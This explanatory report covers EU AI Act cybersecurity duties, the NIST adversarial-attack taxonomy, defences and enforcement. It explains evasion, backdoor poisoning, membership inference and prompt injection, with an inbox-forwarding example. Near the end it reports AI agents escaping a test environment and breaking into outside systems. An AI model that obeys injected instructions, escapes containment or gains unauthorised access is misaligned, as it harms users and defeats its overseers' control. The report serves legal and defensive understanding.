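# Legal Requirements for AI Robustness and Cybersecurity, and What Defences Against Adversarial Attacks Can Deliver

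## Which attacks and defences do the rules refer to?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker might make software name the wrong object in a photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice, or might hide an instruction to a chatbot in a web page. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure against such attacks. This duty falls on the provider, the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

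The Act names several of these attacks but does not explain how they work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies the attacks and provides a common vocabulary for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as AI 100-2, which is voluntary guidance with no legal force. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft successor that focuses on agents (AI systems that act through software tools). It is open for comment until 18 December, and the 2025 edition remains current for now. In Europe, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282, has its own definitions, some of which differ from NIST's in ways that a provider would need to take into account.

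### Why nobody can simply patch a model

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules. If a banking program rounds a sum incorrectly, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and check that everything else still works.

A trained model gets its rules from a training algorithm rather than a programmer. The algorithm runs examples through a model with up to billions of numbers, called parameters, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the parameters until the error is small. Each answer depends on many parameters together, so an engineer cannot trace a mistake to a faulty line of code. The engineer can add a misread image to the training data and retrain the model. This may correct the answers for that image and similar ones, but it may also change answers for other inputs, and an attacker can still search for a new image that fools the retrained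 model.

One explanation Vassilev and colleagues give for such errors is that image models rely on features that do not match human perception. If so, the weakness is inherent in the method, because the model is doing what training optimised it to do. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work. Apostol Vassilev, who led the NIST taxonomy, said in Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), "All models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use." In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

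### Threat models

Whether a system is secure depends on who attacks it. Security engineers therefore write a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has.

An attacker may aim to make a system unusable (an availability attack), make it give wrong or attacker-chosen outputs (an integrity attack), or extract information from it. For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on what the system produces.

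An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to find the worst case. Secrecy is also an unreliable defence because an attacker can train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target, where they often work too. Other black-box methods probe the target directly and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

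Capability means what the attacker can change: the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs to the finished system, or the documents and web pages the system reads while running. The NIST taxonomy has no separate heading for budget, but it refers throughout to limits on the attacker's effort, expressed as a number of queries, a share of the training data, or a maximum change to an image.

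A credit-scoring model, for example, could be attacked by an applicant who can edit only their own form and apply twice a year, or by an employee with write access to ten years of loan records. A defence against the applicant may do nothing to stop the employee.

### The attacks

**Evasion** takes place after training. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which stopped a classifier from recognising them correctly.

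**Data poisoning** means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. This was possible because the filter kept learning from new mail. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, if some training images carry a small patch and a false label, the model learns to associate the patch with that label, and it may behave normally on images without the patch.

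CEN-CENELEC's draft extends the term further to cover data that a system retrieves while running. NIST classifies much the same attack, planting a document in the database that a chatbot consults, as prompt injection. A provider who copies a threat list from one document into the other could count this attack twice or miss it.

**Model poisoning** is tampering with a pre-trained component that others build on. For example, a company might download a free language model and train it further on its own customer letters. A backdoor planted by whoever released the model can survive that extra training. NIST's broader category also covers attacks on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and a dishonest one can send corrupted updates.

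**Confidentiality attacks**, which NIST classes as privacy attacks, extract training data, model parameters or other secrets from a model. Membership inference is a simple case. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the loss tends to be lower on a record from the training set than on a similar record from outside it. An attacker who can estimate the loss on a patient's record can compare it with a threshold to guess whether the patient was in the data. If the model was trained on data from a study of a rare disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis.

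**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone gives a language model instructions that divert it from its intended task. The attacker either types the instructions in (direct injection) or hides them in material that the model will read for a user (indirect injection). For example, an assistant that summarises a user's inbox may open an email containing an instruction to forward other messages to an outside address, and may obey it. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that someone has typed into a form. A jailbreak is a direct injection that aims to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden.

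### How large may a change be?

For images, a threat model usually limits the size of the change, or perturbation. A greyscale image is a list of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a perturbation δ is the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The size of δ is usually measured in one of two ways.

The maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest single change:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

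The Euclidean norm, written L2, adds up all the changes as one would compute a distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An attacker might change the pixel values of a four-pixel image from 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 104, 116, 144 and 160. The differences are +4, −4, +4 and 0, so their maximum norm is 4 grey levels and their Euclidean norm is √48, or about 6.9. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which turns 4 levels into 4/255, or about 0.016. A limit of 4/255 in the maximum norm lets every pixel value rise or fall by up to four grey levels, which people rarely notice.

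Even this limit permits more images than any tester could try. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Each value that is not close to 0 or 255 can take nine levels within the limit, from four below the original to four above. If no value is close to 0 or 255, the number of permitted images is 9 to the power of 150,528, which has more than 143,000 digits.

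A white-box attacker doesn't need to. The same calculus that trains the model also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it makes the error worse. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the current image, y its correct label, L the loss and α a small step size. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The operation Π then brings any pixel outside the limit back within it.

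A robustness figure for one norm is a poor guide to robustness under another. If every value in the 224-by-224 image moves by 4 levels, the Euclidean norm of the change is about 6.1 on the rescaled values. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 is far stricter for changes spread across the whole image, allowing about a third of a grey level per value, but it would let an attacker shift a single value by 127 levels.

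Neither norm describes every attack that matters. Stickers, for example, change a few pixels by a lot. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Norms are even harder to apply to text, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts as pixels can. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example by its "small perturbation", but its separate definition of model evasion sets no limit on the size of the change. A provider who tests only small perturbations would cover the first definition and leave part of the second untested.

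### Measuring success and failure

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A tester then attacks each image within the 4/255 limit, and the classifier still gets 500 right. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. A stronger attack within the same limit might lower this to 30%, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

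Attack success rate describes the same events from the attacker's side, and its value depends on the denominator. In the example, the attack overturned 400 of the 900 correct answers, a success rate of 44%. With language models, the choice of denominator can matter much more. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 tasks and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, the rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per task. The per-task rate is the relevant one if the attacker can retry freely.

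The figures also depend on whether the attacker knows about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. For example, if a system rejects images that look noisy, an adaptive attacker searches for images that fool the classifier and also stay below the noise threshold. Researchers have often published defences that they had tested only against weaker attackers, and others have then broken them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

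### The defences

One defence against evasion is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Another is randomised smoothing, which runs many noisy copies of an input through the model and takes the most common answer. The vote is then used to derive a guarantee that no change to the input below a certain Euclidean size can alter that answer. A third defence, formal verification, uses mathematical logic to check all permitted changes to an input at once. Randomised smoothing and formal verification aim for certified robustness, meaning robustness that is proven, whereas adversarial training offers only test results.

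Defences against poisoning include data sanitisation, which removes suspicious training examples; provenance checks, which compare downloaded data with a cryptographic fingerprint from its publisher to detect later substitution; and model inspection, which searches a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Differential privacy protects confidentiality by adding calibrated noise during training, which limits what anyone can learn from the model about a single record. Query limits also protect confidentiality by making the model slower to copy.

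Developers of language models use safety training to make models refuse harmful requests and rank the developer's instructions above text from outside. Filters, often language models themselves, screen inputs and outputs. System designers can also restrict what the model may read or do, on the assumption that some injections will succeed. For any kind of model, monitoring records inputs and behaviour during use so that the operator can notice an attack and respond.

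### How EU product law works

The AI Act does not specify which defences a provider should use. It follows the New Legislative Framework, a model the EU has long applied to products, in which the law states a general requirement and leaves the technical detail to standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes how this works for AI.

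The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Following it is voluntary, but a provider who does so gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider who takes another route has to show compliance without that presumption. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by 30 April 2025. The draft cybersecurity standard did not go out for comment until May 2026, and a draft does not create a presumption of conformity.

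Before selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check of the product against the law's requirements. Depending on the type of system, the provider does this itself or an independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part. Once the software is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, demand corrections and, if necessary, have it withdrawn. The provider may therefore have to defend its choice of threat model years later, to an official who knows of attacks that did not exist when the choice was made.

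Engineers and lawyers also use "robustness" differently. In machine-learning research, it covers resistance to both accidents and deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in the Act as concerning unintended errors and faults, with deliberate attacks covered by cybersecurity. On this reading, "robust accuracy" in the research sense is mostly evidence of whether a system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

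Moreover, most research measures models rather than the systems that the law regulates. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), which analysed the Act when it was still a proposal, concluded that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to the model inside it. A provider with a vulnerable model might still comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system, though the analysis warned that this might not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging technology.

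## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Article 15 of the AI Act sets out the robustness and cybersecurity requirements in five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full. They use terms such as "appropriate", "consistently" and "resilient", and give no figures, such as a minimum robust accuracy. How much these terms require depends on Articles 8 and 9, and on standards that are mostly unfinished.

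### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three respects throughout its lifecycle. The rule applies to how the provider designs and develops the system, so the provider cannot comply by only putting a warning in the manual.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, rather than providers, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The list does not mention cybersecurity. If robustness in the Act means only resistance to accidents, as Nolte and colleagues argue, benchmarks for resistance to attack are covered at best by that last category. The paragraph sets no deadline.

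Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect.

Paragraph 3 calls for the "relevant" metrics without naming them, so the provider chooses. Nolte and colleagues point out that this choice also affects robustness figures, because researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on clean and altered inputs. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 would default. The model flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 60 of the other 950, so it is right about 930 people, or 93%. Then the applicants who would default learn how to fill in the form to avoid being flagged. The model now flags only 10 of them and still wrongly flags 60 others. Accuracy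 falls only to 90%, but the share of defaulters the model misses rises from 20% to 80%.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. For example, a hospital tool might fall back on a fixed checklist when a new scanner sends images in an unfamiliar format.

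The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. A lender sees repayments only from people it accepted, so a model that wrongly rejects a group of applicants never receives the data that would correct it. Nolte and colleagues note that feedback loops can also affect a model that no longer learns, because its decisions may change the population it is later used on. They think the accuracy requirement in paragraph 1 could still oblige the provider to address such loops.

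Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

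The Commission's original 2021 proposal called only for measures to prevent and control attacks, and it did not mention model poisoning or confidentiality attacks. The final Act also calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, so a provider needs a working security process as well as a strong model. The provider of a credit-scoring model, for example, might prevent attacks by limiting who can edit past loan records, and detect them by checking those records for sudden shifts. It could respond by pausing retraining, and resolve the problem by restoring an earlier, clean copy of the data.

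The words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out a measure that does not fit the system. A company that trains a model once, on records that only a few of its staff can edit, has less reason to guard against poisoning than one that trains on web pages. The list is also not exhaustive. It omits prompt injection, but an injected instruction alters a system's outputs, so the general duty at the start of paragraph 5 should cover such attacks. Jailbreaks are a harder case because the attacker may be a customer entitled to use the system, and it is debatable whether such a person is an "unauthorised third party". Nolte and colleagues class jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter, which suggests a broad reading.

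They also read "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 as a stricter duty than plain "resilient" in paragraph 5, because paragraph 4 covers accidents, which are mostly within the provider's control, and paragraph 5 covers attacks, which are not. The drafting history gives some reason to doubt this reading. The 2021 proposal had plain "resilient" in both places, and legislators later added "as possible" to paragraph 4. A provider's lawyer could well argue that those words are a concession to providers, because they limit the duty to what is possible.

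### How Articles 8 and 9 limit the duty

Article 8 requires providers to meet Article 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems, taking into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements and keeps the 87 that impose a duty on providers or on organisations that use the systems. It drops Article 8 because that article creates no obligation of its own, which is correct, but Article 8 still affects how strict the other requirements are. Only a minority of the 87 duties directly address risks specific to AI, and most call for processes or documents. A provider could therefore meet many of these duties without making its model any harder to attack.

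Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process that the provider repeats throughout the AI system's lifecycle. The provider identifies and evaluates known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adds any that emerge once the system is in use, and takes measures against them. It must first remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and give deployers (the organisations that use the system) the information they need. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring model might delete a free-text field that applicants use to manipulate their scores, send borderline applications to a human, and tell the bank which manipulations the model still misses.

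Some risk will remain after these measures. Article 9 permits this residual risk if it is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law does not require complex models to resist every attack. Nobody can anticipate every future attack, and nobody can guarantee complete protection even against a known one, because attackers adapt to each defence.

The state of the art limits what the law can expect a provider to do, whereas the limit on residual risk applies to the danger that remains afterwards. Suppose a provider has applied every accepted defence to the image classifier in a medical device, and an outsider can still fool it reliably and endanger patients. On the most natural reading, Article 8's reference to the state of the art would not excuse the provider, because the risk would still be unacceptable under Article 9. The provider would have to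 redesign the device, narrow its intended purpose or keep it off the market.

### The Joint Research Centre's four principles

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it set out four principles for meeting the cybersecurity requirement. The first is to focus on whole systems rather than models. The second is that compliance depends on a security risk assessment, which starts from the system's design, identifies the risks and selects measures against them. The third is that providers should work on security continuously and combine proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI. In the credit example, a provider would both restrict access to the loan database and test for poisoned records.

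The fourth principle is that the state of the art for securing AI models has limits. The European Commission analysis therefore warns that some systems built on emerging technologies may be unable to comply, at least until their developers introduce new controls that are proven to work. It uses "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, not the latest research. A provider therefore need not adopt a newly published defence that may soon be broken, and citing one would do little to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

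Nolte and colleagues agree that the system as a whole has to comply, but argue that the provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results, because paragraph 5 names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. On this reading, a provider can't skip testing its model just because the safeguards around it look strong. The wording of paragraph 5 favours their view, and so does practice, since a provider can't tell how much the safeguards have to catch until it knows how often the model fails.

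Separate test results for a filter and a model aren't enough to work out how many attacks will get past both, because their failures may be related. Suppose a filter stops 90% of a set of attacks, and the model behind it resists half of the same set. If the failures are unrelated, 5% of the attacks succeed, but if every attack that passes the filter also fools the model, 10% succeed. An adaptive attacker who designs inputs to pass the filter may succeed more often.

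### Terms that the Act leaves open

Nolte and colleagues trace how the Act came to separate robustness from cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds and a 2020 Commission white paper both listed resilience to attack under technical robustness. The 2021 proposal was the first official document to place it under cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act, part of its explanatory preamble, still treats it as part of technical robustness.

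The split also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of cyber threats includes accidental causes. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under the 2019 law is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirement to the extent that the certificate covers it. "Cybersecurity" therefore has a wider meaning in the certificate than in the AI Act's requirement.

The Act does not define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time might count as consistent performance, where variance measures how far a figure such as accuracy strays from its average. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on the context. Security is harder to judge this way, because a newly published, stronger attack can lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy even though the model hasn't changed. It is then unclear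 whether the classifier's performance has become inconsistent or the first figure was too high.

The meaning of "lifecycle" is also uncertain. Elsewhere the Act uses "lifetime", which may mean the same thing or may cover only the period of use. The requirements do not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. "Lifecycle" may still imply that providers should consider accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the design stage, not just before launch.

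The Act also separates "AI specific vulnerabilities" from system vulnerabilities in general, without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose a test that involves imagining the AI model replaced with hand-written rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. A stolen database password would be just as useful to an attacker after the swap, so that vulnerability is not specific to AI. An invisible change to the pixels of a scan would probably lose its effect, which makes vulnerability to such changes AI-specific. The test gives no clear answer when applicants game an AI credit-scoring system, because they can game hand-written rules too, for instance by reporting an income just above a known threshold.

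"Model flaws" is the vaguest item in paragraph 5, and Nolte and colleagues criticise its vagueness. It appears in a list of attacks, although a flaw is a property of the model, not something an attacker does. Read broadly, it could cover almost any weakness of a trained model, including the sensitivity to small changes that makes adversarial examples possible.

### When the duties start to apply

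None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. Two groups of systems have different dates:

| Why the system is high-risk | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its use appears in Annex III | Hiring, credit, education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
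| It is a regulated product under Annex I, or a safety component of one | Medical devices, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the standards and other guidance for providers were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs unnecessarily. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

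Under the revised Article 111, a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that this exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual unit, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

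This could discourage security work. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". That is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Older systems never had such an assessment, so the definition is awkward to apply to them. A provider may worry that retraining an old model to resist attacks would bring the whole product under the Act.

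### What else changed in 2026

The Omnibus left Articles 8, 9 and 15 unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the reforms "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. She is right about the text of Article 15, because providers will face the same undefined terms in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026. But some changes to related provisions alter who has to follow the article.

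Machines with AI safety functions are now largely outside the Act's scope. The European Union moved them to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements no longer apply directly, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and other products still within scope, the Commission may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own legislation gives equivalent or higher protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

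A new paragraph in Article 42 covers products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. If such a product meets the conditions in Article 12 of that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but not the parts on accuracy and robustness. The European Union copied this existing rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

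### Fines

A provider that breaches its obligations for a high-risk system, including Article 15, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Article 99 of the original Act sets these maximums, and the Omnibus did not change them.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 was already the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. The European Union extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise but are not yet large. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. A large company still faces the higher of the two amounts, which is €60 million if its turnover is €2 billion.

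The Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, such as a hiring tool that a chatbot company builds on its own language model. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate with an investigation or correct a fault. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the provider's technical and organisational measures. If a new attack succeeds against a company that applied accepted defences, that company should therefore pay less than one that had none.

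## What do other laws require?

Many high-risk systems run on a general-purpose model from another company. For example, a recruitment firm might build its candidate-ranking tool on a language model from OpenAI. The AI Act's separate rules for such models have applied since August 2025. Some high-risk systems also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

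Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 114* (European Commission) allows the provider's own staff or independent outsiders to do the testing.

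Adversarial testing under Article 55 looks for systemic risks, for example by trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model could resist all such attempts and still rank a candidate first because the CV contained a hidden instruction to do so. The recruitment firm therefore can't rely on its supplier's Article 55 tests to show that its own tool meets Article 15.

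Article 55 doesn't name any particular attack. Recital 115 of the Act mentions model theft and the circumvention of safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. It doesn't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples.

### The Code of Practice

The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company that signs to write a framework for managing systemic risks. The company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and complete a full assessment before releasing a model. One suggested method is to review training data for signs of poisoning.

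Safeguards have to withstand people trying to defeat them, for instance by jailbreaking the model or training it further to remove its refusals. Evaluators must check whether the safeguards work as planned and how easily someone could get round them. In most cases the company must also bring in independent external evaluators. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate, so each company has to justify its own threshold.

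The security commitments are mostly about preventing theft of the model's parameters, or weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters and study it with white-box access. The company must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders, and choose its measures accordingly. Examples are encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and keeping a register of every device that stores them. The duties cover physical security as well as cybersecurity, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes.

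The Code also uses "state of the art" more strictly than the rules for high-risk systems, where it means accepted good practice. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reads the Code as requiring companies to exceed best practice. A company that has signed the Code may therefore have to explain why it isn't using a promising new defence.

The Code is stricter on some points than the Act it supports. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

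Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but the Code has a weaker legal effect because only the standard would create a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore find a provider's testing inadequate even if it accepts that the provider did everything in the Code. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

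### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor the use of released models.

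If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring it. It can also evaluate a model itself, order specific measures and impose fines of up to 3% of annual turnover. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

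He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. During the summer, agents from OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

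On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and the Code applies to the period before release. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on the market when it escaped, because the exclusion would no longer apply.

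In both incidents, the models carried out the attacks and were not the target. An investigation would therefore test the duties to contain models and manage risk, but might do little to clarify how well a model must resist jailbreaks or poisoned data.

The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. In July the Commission promised in its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to strengthen its ability to evaluate models before release.

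### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from door locks to operating systems. The AI Act adds rules specific to AI, according to Jugel's AI Office presentation, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (2025).

Annex I of the law contains the essential requirements. A manufacturer must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. The product must control access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, keep its essential functions available, record security-relevant activity and accept security updates. The manufacturer must also list the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates.

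Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements start to apply to hiring, credit and other Annex III systems. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The first supporting standard, published on 18 November, sets out generic principles, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

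Article 12, which links this law to Article 15 of the AI Act, sets three conditions for a high-risk system that falls under both:

- The product meets the essential requirements in Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
- The EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer formally takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

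The last condition removes much of the benefit, because to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, a manufacturer must first work out what it is, and that is the difficult part of complying with Article 15 directly. The link between the two laws mainly reduces paperwork, since the manufacturer can usually deal with both in one conformity assessment. That assessment follows the AI Act's procedure by default. For certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as biometric readers, the cybersecurity part follows the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure, which is sometimes stricter.

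Many high-risk systems can't use the link because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover them. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU legislation. It also generally excludes software that customers use only as an online service, unless the service supports a function of a product, as the cloud storage behind a security camera does. A credit-scoring model that runs on its provider's servers and that banks reach through a browser would probably be excluded.

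### Do rules for software flaws cover adversarial examples?

Software that monitors students through a laptop camera during an exam is a high-risk system under the AI Act. Because students install it on their own computers, it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act. A student might find that a certain printed pattern on a shirt stops the model from detecting a phone.

Several of the essential requirements don't help here. The student is an authorised user, so access controls don't prevent the attack. Nobody has tampered with stored or transmitted data either, because the camera has accurately recorded a real shirt. An update might deal with this pattern but not with a new one.

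The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities comes closer. The law defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a model's sensitivity to odd patterns. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. A model's weakness to a pattern that works on an ordinary shirt in an ordinary bedroom would meet that test, though a weakness to an attack that needs white-box access and control over every pixel might not.

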